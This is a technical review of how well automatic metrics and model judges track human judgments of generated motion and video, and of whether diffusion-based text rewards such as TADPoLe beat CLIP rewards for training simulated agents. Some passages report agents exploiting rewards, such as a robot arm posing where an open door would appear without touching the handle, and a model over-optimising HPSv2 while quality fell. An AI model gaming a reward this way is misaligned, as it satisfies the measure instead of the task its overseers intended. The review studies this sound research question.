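| | R-Precision (top match) | FID (lower is better) | Order by human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human motion | 0.511 | 0.002 | 1st |
| DiMo | 0.528 | 0.047 | 2nd |
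| MotionGPT-3 | 0.553 | 0.208 | 3rd |
| MotionGPT | 0.492 | 0.232 | 4th |

R-Precision reverses people's ranking of the top three. People preferred the recorded motion to MotionGPT-3's in 74% of 200 comparisons, although MotionGPT-3 has the higher R-Precision. *DiMo* attributes this to an encoder that recognises motions most easily when they resemble its training data. FID ranks all four in the same order as people do, the opposite of what the 2023 coefficients would suggest. But recorded motion is bound to do well on FID, which measures the distance to recorded motion. The conclusion that FID is the better guide also favours the paper's own model.

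The formula for $\rho_n$ suggests why a metric might work on early systems and fail on later ones. As systems improve and become more alike, $V$ shrinks, and errors that were once small compared with the differences between systems begin to determine the ranking.

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), a larger study, checked sample-level agreement and found weaker results for MoBERT. Ten annotators chose the most natural of four motions in more than 18,000 groups. When all ten judged the same 312 groups, they were unanimous on 82% of them. The study then tested whether each metric preferred the motion that people had chosen. On two test sets, the coordinate errors were right in 45% to 63% of pairs, and MoBERT in 49% and 52%, no better than chance. A simple check of contact between the body and the ground reached 72% and 70%. MotionCritic, a model trained on about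 47,000 of the human preferences, reached 85%, and 81% on motions from a different generator.

The annotators judged only movement quality, whereas MoBERT learned mainly to match motion with text. The later study's test was also harder, because each group contained only motions that one generator produced for one prompt or action. Voas and colleagues pooled motions from all five systems, so a metric could gain some sample-level correlation just by distinguishing between the systems.

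Despite these results, the older metrics are still used. *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills* (2026) evaluates text alignment with R-Precision and Multimodal Distance, although Voas and colleagues advised against using Multimodal Distance. It also trains its own encoder, so its scores can't be compared directly with those from another encoder.

### Twelve video models and four instruments

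*Improving Dynamic Object Interactions in Text-to-Video Generation with AI Feedback* (Furuta, Zen and colleagues, 2024) compares human judgements, two model judges and a set of automatic scores on the same video models. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model in eleven ways. One version continued training on the model's own videos without a reward. The other ten paired each of two algorithms, RWR and DPO, with each of five rewards: a CLIP score, two predictors of human preference for images (HPSv2 and PickScore), the amount of motion, and yes-or-no verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro. RWR gives more weight to videos with a high reward, while DPO also makes the worse video of a pair less likely.

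Gemini, GPT-4o and people accepted or rejected videos for 160 prompts about moving objects. VBench, a standard set of automatic measures, supplied further scores. The table shows five of the twelve models, and its last row gives the correlation with human judgments across all twelve.

| Model | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | VBench overall consistency | VBench imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
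| Before fine-tuning | 19.4% | 52.7% | 44.5% | 0.1587 | 41.16 |
| DPO with CLIP score | 24.5% | 52.8% | 45.9% | 0.1598 | 40.65 |
| RWR with amount of motion | 24.1% | 55.9% | 44.8% | 0.1592 | 40.06 |
| RWR with Gemini verdicts | 31.1% | 56.4% | 46.8% | 0.1610 | 40.72 |
| DPO with Gemini verdicts | 34.1% | 56.2% | 46.2% | 0.1602 | 40.61 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The two models trained on Gemini's verdicts ranked highest in ratings by people, Gemini and GPT-4o, and on VBench's overall consistency. The DPO version came first with people, and the RWR version came first on the other three measures. Imaging quality was highest for the original model, which people accepted least often. A sharp picture can score well on imaging quality even if the object in it fails to move as the prompt describes. Furuta and colleagues also report that average CLIP score, HPSv2,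 PickScore and amount of motion correlated only weakly with people's acceptance rates.

The measures differ most in the share of videos they rate acceptable. Gemini accepted more than half of the original model's videos, while people accepted a fifth. Fine-tuning with DPO on Gemini's verdicts raised the human acceptance rate by 14.7 percentage points but Gemini's by only 3.5. Across the twelve models, a human acceptance rate 10 points higher goes with a Gemini rate about 2.4 points higher. If Gemini had the same error rates for every model, that would mean it accepted roughly 72% of the videos that people accepted and 48% of those they rejected. This inference from averages suggests that Gemini and people agree poorly on individual videos, even though their acceptance rates correlate respectably across models. In an easier test, Gemini had preferred a real video to a generated one in 90.3%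 of pairs.

The correlation of 0.75 also depends on the two models trained with Gemini's verdicts, and drops to 0.38 without them. On the 40 prompts not used in fine-tuning, however, it is 0.74 even without those two models. The remaining ten models differ more on these prompts, with people accepting between 10% and 25% of their videos, which again fits the idea that judges rank systems better when the systems differ more in quality. Even on these prompts, the top model is RWR with HPSv2 according to Gemini, DPO with HPSv2 according to GPT-4o, and DPO with Gemini's verdicts according to people. Both judges are now old, and a stronger one might well do better.

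### From generated motion to trained agents

The coefficients from these studies don't apply to trained agents. R-Precision and FID depend on encoders trained on human skeletons, and coordinate errors need a recorded motion for each prompt, so none could score a simulated dog without new data. The typical faults also differ. Generated skeletons float, slide their feet and pass through the floor, while a simulated agent obeys the simulator's physics but may stand still, fall or walk sideways. *PP-Motion* (2025) describes a large gap between the motions people consider feasible and those that obey physical laws, so a metric fitted to people's ratings of generated motion may detect faults that a simulated agent seldom has.

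A more serious difference is that the motion generators in the 2023 study had not trained against the metrics under test, whereas an agent spends millions of steps raising its reward. If the metric shares weaknesses with that reward, its errors will consistently favour one method, and averaging won't remove them. In the video study, which is closer to this situation, Furuta and colleagues continued DPO training on HPSv2, and the HPSv2 score kept rising while the share of videos that the model judge accepted fell sharply. This happened even though HPSv2 had learned from human preferences. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* accordingly advises using its critic for training or for evaluation, but not both.

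Evaluations of agents also have fewer independent samples to average. A motion generator produces hundreds of different motions for hundreds of prompts, whereas in a comparison of rewards the effective sample size $n$ is closer to the number of training runs than to the number of rollouts.

The smaller body of evidence on agents shows the same pattern. Model judges make many mistakes on single robot-arm rollouts, and simulator checks can rank policies wrongly even after thousands of rollouts. Low FVD did not predict which video models worked best as rewards.

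### Single verdicts, rankings and rates

Claims about a single rollout, such as "this humanoid is kneeling", require sample-level agreement, as does using a metric to select training data or reward individual rollouts. A study that shows one video per method also needs it to compare those methods, even if the metric ranks systems well elsewhere.

System-level agreement supports a ranking of methods if the study averages over enough independent runs and the methods differ about as much as those in the validation. Under the formula above, a metric with a sample-level correlation of 0.2 would need about 36 independent rollouts per method to reach 0.9, and no number would be enough if the metric were consistently biased towards one method. The agreement must also be on the property used to rank the methods. FID's original coefficients were 0.71 for alignment and 0.27 for naturalness, which would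 have justified some trust in a ranking by alignment but hardly any in one by naturalness.

Neither kind of correlation shows how often a method succeeds, because correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale. A judge that gives a success rate of 56% where people give 31% can still rank methods perfectly. To estimate a method's success rate, an evaluator has to correct for the judge's error rates on that method.

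Disagreement between measures can be informative if each measures a known property. *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* (2026) applies a Qwen3-VL judge, human ratings and motion metrics to the same comparison of methods. It treats distance from chosen keyframes as a measure of consistency with those frames, not of quality, because a motion that departs from them may look more natural. The results for the walking dogs should be read the same way. Their nearly equal returns show that they satisfied the benchmark's formula to a similar degree, but the votes show that only one of them looked like a dog walking.

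## The gains reported for TADPoLe over CLIP rewards

In the widest comparison between TADPoLe and a CLIP reward, Luo and colleagues trained robot arms on ten Meta-World tasks. The arms succeeded in 50.6% of rollouts with TADPoLe and 25.0% with VLM-RM, the CLIP reward. TADPoLe did better on eight tasks and worse on pulling a lever, and both rewards reached 100% on closing a drawer. If neither reward were better, a split of eight to one or wider would occur in about 4% of studies. Each figure averages ten seeds with 30 rollouts per seed, and both rewards used the same learning algorithm and settings.

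TADPoLe's lead is proportionally larger for walking. The humanoid trained with Video-TADPoLe earned an average return of 145.6, against 25.5 with the contrastive ViCLIP reward, and the dog earned 60.2 against 14.7. For standing, there was no real difference in return between TADPoLe at 254 and VLM-RM at 247, with standard deviations of 9 and 17. An agent trained on the ground-truth reward earned 288. The case for denoising rewards therefore depends on the results for the robot arm and walking, and on the human votes on poses, where TADPoLe clearly won only for the standing dog.

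### What the success signal achieves alone

Neither reward had to teach the robot arm by itself. At each step the agent received

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{text}}+2\,s_t$$

where $r_t^{\text{text}}$ is the denoising reward or the CLIP reward, and $s_t$ is the sparse success signal, either 0 or 1. An appendix reports what happened when Luo and colleagues removed the text reward and kept only the signal. The average success rate was 50.6%, which happens to be the figure that the main table gives for TADPoLe.

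The match is a coincidence, because the two averages cover different sets of tasks. The appendix covers twelve tasks, including two that no agent solved (inserting a peg and placing an object on a shelf). TADPoLe averaged 42.2% over all twelve, and VLM-RM averaged 20.8%. The signal alone averaged 60.7% on the ten tasks in the main table.

| Task | Signal alone | Signal with CLIP reward (VLM-RM) | Signal with TADPoLe |
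|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0 | 0 | 40.0 ± 49.0 |
| Door close | 99.7 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 39.8 | 100 |
| Drawer open | 74.7 ± 28.7 | 10.0 ± 30.0 | 45.3 ± 46.6 |
| Drawer close | 99.3 ± 2.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Window open | 94.3 ± 5.8 | 9.7 ± 29.0 | 74.0 ± 37.9 |
| Window close | 93.0 ± 16.9 | 0 | 30.0 ± 45.8 |
| Coffee push | 46.3 ± 11.3 | 4.0 ± 12.0 | 18.6 ± 20.5 |
| Button press | 86.7 ± 29.1 | 30.0 ± 45.8 | 73.0 ± 38.5 |
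| Soccer | 12.7 ± 14.1 | 5.3 ± 11.6 | 25.0 ± 15.4 |
| Lever pull | 0 | 11.3 ± 18.3 | 0 |
| Average | 60.7 | 25.0 | 50.6 |

A text reward that was always zero would have won this comparison, beating VLM-RM by 36 points, compared with TADPoLe's 26. So a reward can rank high here without containing any information about the prompt.

Adding TADPoLe to the signal lowered average success on these ten tasks by about 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points that accounts for variation between seeds. The effect on other tasks is harder to predict, since the effect on these ten ranged from a gain of 40 points on opening the door to a loss of 63 on closing the window.

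Luo and colleagues added the signal because an earlier method had done so. In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) considered it crucial because an agent with no feedback from the environment can get stuck on complex tasks. But their main results also plotted an agent trained on the signal alone beside their own, to test what the learned reward added. The signal-only agent made progress on simple tasks such as reaching, but had far more trouble with opening a door or hammering with a simulated hand.

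A control of this kind can change how a result looks. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* reports a score of 28 for Diffusion Reward on a walking task where the environment's raw reward achieves 640. Without that comparison, 28 might look merely weak.

TADPoLe still leads VLM-RM by 26 points, but the control agents, which had neither text reward, did better than both. On average, TADPoLe's reward didn't help the arm; it only hindered it less than VLM-RM's did. The larger claim that TADPoLe's reward can replace the hand-written dense reward on these tasks therefore no longer holds.

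### The authors' reply

Luo and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the signal alone has a higher average than TADPoLe, but argue that TADPoLe is still the better text reward because CLIP reduces performance so much. They add that TADPoLe solves more tasks than either alternative, in particular opening the door, which the others never solved.

TADPoLe solves the most tasks only if one successful rollout is enough to count a task as solved. By that measure it solves nine, while the signal alone and VLM-RM each solve eight. If solving a task means succeeding in at least half of rollouts, the signal alone solves six, TADPoLe four and VLM-RM two. VLM-RM was the only one of the three that ever pulled the lever.

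The door-opening task gives the best evidence that TADPoLe adds something. Four of TADPoLe's ten runs learned to open the door, compared with none of the ten that used the signal alone. Chance would put all four successes on one side about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.09). This is suggestive, but Luo and colleagues picked out this task after seeing the results for all twelve.

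Other agents have opened the same door without a denoising reward. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained arms on ten Meta-World tasks with SAC, the algorithm Rocamonde and colleagues used for their humanoid. The arm opened the door in 50% of evaluations over five seeds when trained with only the success signal, and in 60% when a CLIP reward was added. Fu and colleagues trained for a million steps, while Luo and colleagues trained for 700,000 with TD-MPC. The zero that Luo and colleagues report for the success signal alone may be due more to their set-up than to the difficulty of the task.

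It is also unclear why TADPoLe's four runs succeeded. The denoising reward might have led the arm to the handle because of the prompt, or it might have made the arm move more, so that it opened the door by accident. Huang and colleagues found that a reward for visiting unfamiliar states, which contains no information about the task, helped agents on moderately complex tasks. They also found that their own diffusion-based reward worked less well without its randomness, which they suggest aids exploration. TADPoLe's reward is random too, because it draws new noise at every step. Training on the door with an unrelated prompt, such as "a bowl of fruit", would separate the two explanations. If four runs in ten still opened it, the prompt would not explain the successes.

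### Why a text reward can do harm

A text reward can make an agent worse even though it adds information. Until the arm first succeeds, the success signal is always zero, so only the text reward differs between actions. If that reward is highest somewhere short of the goal, the agent may settle there and never discover that success brings a higher reward.

Fu and colleagues saw this with a contrastive reward. In the door task, the arm moved to where the gripper would be once the door was open, but it never touched the handle. The resulting image presumably looked enough like an open door to score well. In a window task, the arm also moved close to the window without touching its handle.

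TADPoLe's reward seems to create similar traps. On the window-closing task, seven of its ten runs failed in every rollout, while the signal alone averaged 93%. Noise in the reward might slow learning, but it doesn't easily explain seven complete failures.

How much harm CLIP does also depends on the set-up. Five of the ten tasks in Luo and colleagues' main table also appear in Fu and colleagues' study, which allows a rough comparison:

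| Task | Luo: signal alone | Luo: with CLIP | Luo: with TADPoLe | Fu: signal alone | Fu: with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 50 | 60 |
| Drawer open | 74.7 | 10.0 | 45.3 | 20 | 0 |
| Drawer close | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Window open | 94.3 | 9.7 | 74.0 | 80 | 80 |
| Window close | 93.0 | 0 | 30.0 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 72.3 | 23.9 | 57.9 | 62 | 60 |

Adding CLIP lowered performance by 48 points in Luo and colleagues' experiments and by 2 points in Fu and colleagues'. Across all ten of the latter's tasks, performance averaged 37% without CLIP and 38% with it. When Fu and colleagues used a contrastive reward with no success signal, the arm solved no tasks.

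One likely cause is the weight of the text reward. Fu and colleagues multiplied theirs by 0.05 and left the success signal unscaled. Luo and colleagues doubled the success signal and mention no scaling for the CLIP reward. If they left that reward unscaled, its weight relative to the success signal was 0.5, ten times the value Fu and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues tried several weights on two tasks and found that large ones usually did badly. Luo and colleagues report no such search. TADPoLe's reward also had a relative weight of 0.5, but Luo and colleagues had already scaled it to lie roughly between 0 and 1, so equal weights don't mean the two rewards had equal influence.

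The learning algorithms differ as well, so the weight may not be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues also show that an agent can escape the traps if a second agent, trained only on the success signal, takes turns controlling the arm within a rollout. This raised the success rate with LIV, a contrastive model adapted to robots, from 28% to 54%, compared with 37% for the success signal alone. A contrastive reward can apparently help if something stops the arm from getting stuck.

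So TADPoLe does less harm than CLIP with the weight and algorithm that Luo and colleagues used. At a smaller weight, its lead might shrink a great deal, since there would be little harm to avoid.

### Reading 40.0 ± 49.0

The door-opening result looks like a policy that works 40% of the time, give or take a good deal. No such policy existed. If success rates lie between 0 and 100 and average $m$, their standard deviation can't exceed

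$$\sqrt{m\,(100-m)}$$

and it reaches this limit only if every rate is 0 or 100. For $m=40$ the limit is 49.0, exactly the figure in the table. Four policies opened the door in all 30 rollouts, and six never did.

The same arithmetic applies to other entries. TADPoLe's 30.0 ± 45.8 for closing the window comes from three perfect runs and seven failures, as does VLM-RM's result for pressing the button. VLM-RM's 10.0 ± 30.0 for opening the drawer comes from one perfect run and nine failures. On these tasks, the success rate is the share of training runs that worked, because each trained policy either always succeeds or always fails.

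Someone who uses the method to train a single policy to open the door will probably get one that can't. But the success signal shows which runs worked, so they could train several policies and keep the best. If the true chance of success is 40% per run, five runs give a 92% chance of at least one working policy. The per-run chance is uncertain, though, with a 95% interval of 12% to 74% from ten runs.

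The spread also weakens most of the task-by-task comparisons with VLM-RM. For opening the door, four good runs against none gives the same p-value as before, 0.09. For closing it, the difference between ten good runs and eight could easily be due to chance. Of TADPoLe's eight wins, only opening the window and playing soccer are clear on their own, and pressing the button is borderline.

The average gain is much more reliable than the gains on individual tasks, because it combines 100 runs for each reward. Allowing for the spread within every task, the 95% interval for TADPoLe's lead over VLM-RM runs from about 17 to 34 points. The overall gain therefore remains after accounting for seed variation, although several of the wins on individual tasks do not.

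### Walking, with unequal tuning

For walking, the agent received no success signal, so whatever it learned came from the text reward. The main doubt is about tuning, because Luo and colleagues tuned the denoising reward's weights and window length partly on walking itself. ViCLIP had no weights to tune, and they kept its window at eight frames, the number its developers use.

Luo and colleagues' search over weights suggests how much picking the top-scoring pair can overstate performance. In the search, the winning pair scored 226 for walking, but the same weights averaged 146 over five seeds in the main results. They don't report the number of seeds or the spread for the search, so the 226 could come from a single lucky run, and 146 is the more trustworthy figure. It is slightly below the 152 that the second-best pair scored in the search, so the chosen weights may not be the best ones.

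The search also gives some reassurance:

| Weight on alignment | Weight on reconstruction | Return for walking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2000 | 2.7 |
| 1000 | 2000 | 121.2 |
| 2000 | 200 | 226.3 |
| 2000 | 1000 | 152.3 |
| 2000 | 2000 | 90.2 |

Four of the five settings beat ViCLIP's 25.5 by a wide margin. The first, which gives reconstruction ten times the weight of alignment, does far worse. A researcher who picked one of these settings at random would probably have beaten ViCLIP, although the figures have no reported spread.

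The choice of window can't account for much of the lead either. Picking the best of four could add about 22 points to the humanoid's return, but its lead is 120. For the dog, whose runs varied less, this could explain about 4 points of its 46-point lead. The dog is also the cleaner test of the weights, since Luo and colleagues had chosen them on the humanoid.

The lead is also unlikely to come from chance variation between training runs. A Welch test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the humanoid and below 0.001 for the dog. Even ViCLIP's best humanoid run scored at most about 106, well below Video-TADPoLe's average, because with five runs no return can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean.

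Allowing for unequal tuning therefore shrinks the walking gain, perhaps by a fifth for the humanoid and a tenth for the dog. To eliminate the humanoid gain, tuning would have to improve ViCLIP's result about fivefold. That isn't impossible, since changing the weights alone moved TADPoLe's result from 2.7 to 226, but ViCLIP has fewer settings to adjust. The obvious ones to tune first would be the number of frames and the time between them.

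A smaller doubt of the same kind applies to the robot arm results. Luo and colleagues write that they reused the settings from the pose experiments without modification, which means noise levels from 400 to 500. The published code, *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning (TADPoLe)*, hosted on GitHub by brown-palm, sets a base noise level of 400 in its example command for standing but 500 in the one for Meta-World. If the published results used 500, the denoising reward was adjusted for the arm. The example doesn't establish which value produced the table, and a change of this size would not obviously account for a 26-point lead.

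### Whether the CLIP reward had a fair chance

A comparison can treat two methods identically and still favour one of them. Rocamonde and colleagues developed VLM-RM on a different humanoid in a different environment, though both environments run on the MuJoCo physics engine. They also trained for ten million steps instead of two million and used shorter rollouts, so their agents had 100,000 attempts at a pose, against about 6,700 for Luo and colleagues' agents. But Luo and colleagues used TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model of the environment, so we can't tell from the number of attempts alone which agents had the better opportunity to learn.

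The appearance of the scene may matter more. In Rocamonde and colleagues' test, new textures raised success at kneeling from 36% to 91%, and then adding a fixed camera raised it to 100%. They replaced the original camera because it moved with the agent, which made some poses impossible to judge. They did not try the new camera with the old textures, so the camera might matter more when the scene looks less realistic. The same CLIP model with the same prompt can seem to be a poor reward or an excellent one depending on how the simulator renders the scene.

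The CLIP reward evidently works to some extent in Luo and colleagues' scene. The humanoid trained with it to stand earned 247 points, within 14% of the agent trained on the ground-truth reward, which a broken implementation of VLM-RM would not have achieved. Other textures or a better camera angle might still have helped with kneeling, where the crowd was almost evenly divided.

Luo and colleagues note that Meta-World's synthetic graphics look unlike the images Stable Diffusion was trained on, and they describe no changes to the graphics. TADPoLe's lead there may partly reflect greater tolerance of unrealistic graphics. That would be a real advantage for anyone who can't alter the simulator, but it would matter little to someone who could improve the textures in an afternoon. Better textures might also help the denoising reward, so the gap might not close.

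The prompts for the robot arm may also have put CLIP at a disadvantage. The appendix lists short phrases such as "closing a door" and "pulling a lever", which don't mention a robot, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues' prompts always named the robot in the picture. One of Luo and colleagues' illustrations uses the longer wording "a robot arm is closing the door of a black safe". They gave both rewards the same prompt, but did not test whether CLIP would have done better with the longer one.

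For walking, the contrastive reward had a different disadvantage: its model was fairly small. Luo and colleagues used a ViCLIP model developed from ViT-L-14, one of the three smaller CLIP sizes with which Rocamonde and colleagues' agents never learned to kneel. Video-TADPoLe used a larger video generator, with about 1.5 billion parameters, so some of its lead may come from size. Luo and colleagues also tried the largest CLIP model on walking. The humanoid trained with it stayed upright but barely moved, as one would expect from a reward that scores each frame separately.

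The measured gains are still valid despite these differences, because both rewards were tested under the same conditions, but they apply only to the versions tested. The experiments don't show that a well-adapted contrastive reward would do worse on the robot arm, or that a larger contrastive video model would do worse at walking.

### What survives

The walking result is the strongest evidence for the reported gains. The agents had no success signal, the lead is several times larger than the likely effect of choosing the best window, and it appears on two very different bodies. Video-TADPoLe leads ViCLIP by roughly 100 points on the humanoid and 40 on the dog, even after allowing for the choice of window. The dog still walks poorly, with about a fifth of the return that the ground-truth reward produced.

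On Meta-World, TADPoLe's lead over VLM-RM is too large to be explained by random seeds. But the success signal worked better alone, so the lead shows only that TADPoLe interfered with it less than VLM-RM did. The door task is the only one where TADPoLe may have supplied something the signal lacked, and that evidence comes from four runs. On the standing task, where a formula can check the humanoid's pose and Luo and colleagues had tuned their weights, TADPoLe showed no measurable gain over CLIP.

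## Later comparisons of generative and contrastive rewards

Three later studies compared contrastive rewards with methods that turn the prompt into an example of the requested behaviour and reward the agent for resembling it. The example-based methods did better in all three, but none of them is a denoising reward. The only one of these studies that also tested TADPoLe, which does use a denoising reward, found that it did worse than a contrastive baseline. Adapt2Act trained policies on denoising rewards but had no contrastive baseline. Whether the three results favour generative rewards depends on what else differed between the methods compared.

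### The same recordings, encoder and world model

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024), in *GenRL*, ran the most tightly controlled of these comparisons. GenRL works in four steps:

1. It trains a world model on recordings from the simulator. This network compresses each frame into a short code and predicts how the code changes when the agent acts.
2. A second network, the connector, learns to turn a vector describing eight frames back into the codes of those frames. The vector comes from the contrastive model InternVideo2.
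3. InternVideo2 turns the prompt into a vector too, and from it the connector produces a sequence of codes for the requested behaviour.
4. The policy practises inside the world model, and its reward is the similarity between its own codes and the target codes:

$$r=\cos\left(g(s^{\text{agent}}),\,g(s^{\text{target}})\right)$$

Here $s$ is a code and $g$ is a layer taken from the world model. A user can also decode the target codes into images before training to check whether the system has misread the prompt.

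The third step relies on a small network called the aligner, which moves the prompt's vector towards the video vectors. This is needed because InternVideo2 places text and video in different regions of its embedding space even when they match. Without the aligner, GenRL's average score in one test fell from 0.76 to 0.17, below the contrastive baseline's 0.67.

That baseline, WM-CLIP, uses the same world model and the same InternVideo2, but it predicts InternVideo2's vector from the world model's codes rather than the reverse. Its reward is the similarity between that vector and the prompt's. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested both methods on 14 tasks with ten seeds. They measured performance by ground-truth reward, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1. The table gives averages with standard errors.

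| Reward | Encoder | Learner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | SigLIP, single images | TD3 | 0.23 ± 0.04 |
| Contrastive | SigLIP, single images | World model | 0.30 ± 0.02 |
| Contrastive | InternVideo2, eight frames | TD3 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Contrastive | InternVideo2, eight frames | World model | 0.70 ± 0.04 |
| GenRL | InternVideo2, eight frames | World model | 0.80 ± 0.02 |

Changing the type of reward added 0.10. Changing the encoder from SigLIP to InternVideo2 added 0.40 when the contrastive reward and world model stayed the same, and replacing TD3 with the world model added 0.29. Comparing GenRL only with the first row would therefore overstate the effect of the reward, because most of the 0.57 gain came from the other changes. RLZero's 83.2% win rate over a policy trained on SigLIP similarity has the same problem, since the learning algorithm changed along with the reward.

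The 0.10 difference is probably real. GenRL did better on 11 tasks and worse on one, with two ties. Tasks in the same environment share a world model, so it is safer to compare environments than tasks. GenRL has the higher average in all five environments (two-sided p = 0.06). The variation across the ten seeds may also understate the full variation, because the team trained the world model only once per environment.

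The recordings came from the test environments and included agents learning the tasks in the table. Both methods had these recordings, so they don't explain the gap, but the scores mostly measure how well each reward can retrieve a behaviour that the recordings already contain. The comparison also can't show that a generator interprets prompts better than a contrastive model, because InternVideo2 interprets the prompt in both cases and the behaviour is generated by a world model trained on the simulator, not by a general-purpose image or video generator.

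### A generator that has already watched the task

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TeViR*, used a text-to-video diffusion model. It receives the first frame of a rollout and the instruction, and generates eight key frames that lead from there to the finished task. The agent's reward depends on how far it has got through this sequence:

$$r_t=\sigma(z_t,\hat z_h)+0.125\,h+\mathbb 1\left[\sigma(z_t,\hat z_7)>\theta\right]+r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

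The current frame is $z_t$, the generated frames are $\hat z_0$ to $\hat z_7$, and $\sigma$ is a similarity averaged over three camera views. The index $h$ marks the best match among the frames the agent has reached so far. The agent has to approximate each frame before the next one becomes available, so it can't skip the middle frames and still collect the reward for the last one. The third term is a bonus of 1 for a close match with the final frame, and $r_t^{\text{expl}}$ rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states.

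In the test without environment feedback, Chen and colleagues trained policies on eight Meta-World tasks with three seeds each. The contrastive baseline was RoboCLIP, which scores a whole rollout by its similarity to the text and gives the agent one reward at the end. RoboCLIP failed on almost every task, while TeViR learned all eight, though not always with 100% success. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 49.1%, but don't say over which baseline or whether they mean percentage points. Results for individual tasks appear only as learning curves, and three seeds are too few for a firm conclusion about any one task.

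TeViR's generator was trained on expert videos from the test environment, 30 for each task and camera view, while RoboCLIP received only the instruction. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the reward type from the effect of access to demonstrations of the exact tasks. TeViR also had a reward at every step, an exploration bonus, and a threshold and camera weights chosen for each task. Chen and colleagues don't describe giving RoboCLIP any of these, although their tests on two tasks indicate that TeViR learns slowly and poorly without the bonus.

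Two other baselines show that demonstrations and a generative model were not enough by themselves. VIPER rewards frames to which a video-prediction model assigns high probability, and Diffusion Reward uses the uncertainty of a video diffusion model. Both learned from expert videos but failed on most tasks without the success signal. This result supports TeViR's specific method more than generative rewards in general.

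The method depends heavily on accurate video. When the researchers corrupted one in eight generated frames with irrelevant or out-of-order images, the success rate at closing a window fell from 96.7% to 56.7%. A generator that had never seen Meta-World would presumably make more such mistakes.

### A generator trained on other robots

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, from December 2025, avoids this overlap in its main test. Its method, GenReward, starts from the video generator CogVideoX, which the researchers fine-tuned on the Bridge dataset of real robot videos and not on Meta-World. The generator makes a goal video from the prompt and a starting image. Every 128 steps, GenReward encodes the agent's recent frames with the generator's own encoder and measures their similarity to the goal video. CLIP then picks the frame of the goal video that best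 fits the prompt, and another network estimates how likely the agent's action is to lead to that frame. The total is

$$r=0.01\,r^{\text{video}}+10^{-5}\,r^{\text{frame}}+r^{\text{env}}$$

where $r^{\text{env}}$ is the environment's own reward. On five hard Meta-World tasks, this was the dense hand-written reward, so the experiment asks whether generated video helps an agent that already has a good deal of guidance. It apparently does. The return rose from 193 to 582 for picking an object out of a hole, from 398 to 822 for picking from a bin, and from 154 to 814 for placing an object on a shelf.

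GenReward did better than RoboCLIP on these tasks, and RoboCLIP did better than TADPoLe, whose arm never touched the object in the bin task. This is the only later test of a denoising reward against a contrastive one, and it reverses their ranking in the original TADPoLe experiments. It is not strong evidence against TADPoLe, because the study doesn't report how TADPoLe's reward was weighted or whether the baselines also received the environment's reward, and a bad weight can make a text reward useless. The study also lists RoboCLIP among the methods that need demonstrations, so RoboCLIP may have had more than the prompt to work with. In the TADPoLe study, every agent had already failed the shelf task.

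The reported spread covers ten episodes, with no mention of separate training runs, so it may say nothing about how much the results would change with another seed. A second set of experiments, with a different learning algorithm, gives numbers for RoboCLIP:

| Task | Environment reward alone | RoboCLIP | GenReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking (return) | 640 ± 74 | 695 ± 94 | 782 ± 110 |
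| Hopper, standing (return) | 646 ± 161 | 589 ± 44 | 821 ± 96 |
| Simulated hand, opening a door (success) | 60% ± 20 | 70% ± 20 | 90% ± 10 |
| Meta-World arm, reaching (success) | 25% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 | 85% ± 5 |

GenReward scores highest on every task, though its lead over RoboCLIP on walking is smaller than the spread of either method's results. The generator was not fine-tuned for the walker or hopper tasks. Replacing the generated walking video with a real one gave a return of 784, practically the same, so the generated video was as useful as a real demonstration.

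However, GenReward itself relies partly on a contrastive model, CLIP, which chooses the goal frame. When the frame was chosen at random instead, the walker's return fell from 782 to 663, not far above the 640 from the environment's reward alone. In the task of picking up and placing an object, videos in which objects teleported still raised the return from 454 to 574. Normal videos raised it to 796, so about a third of the gain didn't require a physically possible example.

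### The same pictures and captions

Since policy training introduces so many differences, it helps to test the scoring separately. Researchers show a diffusion model and a CLIP model the same image with several captions and count how often each model picks the right one. The diffusion model's choice is the caption with the lowest average error in predicting the added noise:

$$L(x,c)=\mathbb E_{k,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_k,k,c)\right\|^2$$

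Here $x_k$ is the image $x$ at noise level $k$, and $c$ is the caption. Researchers call this a diffusion classifier. For a given image and noise, it ranks captions in the same order as TADPoLe's comparative reconstruction term, because the unprompted error in that term doesn't depend on the caption. The tests don't cover TADPoLe's more heavily weighted alignment term.

Early results favoured diffusion models. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) reported a score of 38.5% on Winoground for a diffusion model, against 28.2% for a mid-sized CLIP model. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A model has to match both images to the right captions, which guessing achieves 25% of the time.

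*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten benchmarks and larger CLIP models. The table shows the percentage correct for two diffusion models and for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which has the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Stable Diffusion 3 medium | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
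|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 34 | 18 | 40 |
| Word order, COCO captions | 25 | 16 | 33 |
| Relations, VisMin | 13 | 44 | 9 |
| Relations, SugarCrepe | 68 | 58 | 72 |
| Relations, ARO | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Relative position, SPEC | 29 | 43 | 28 |
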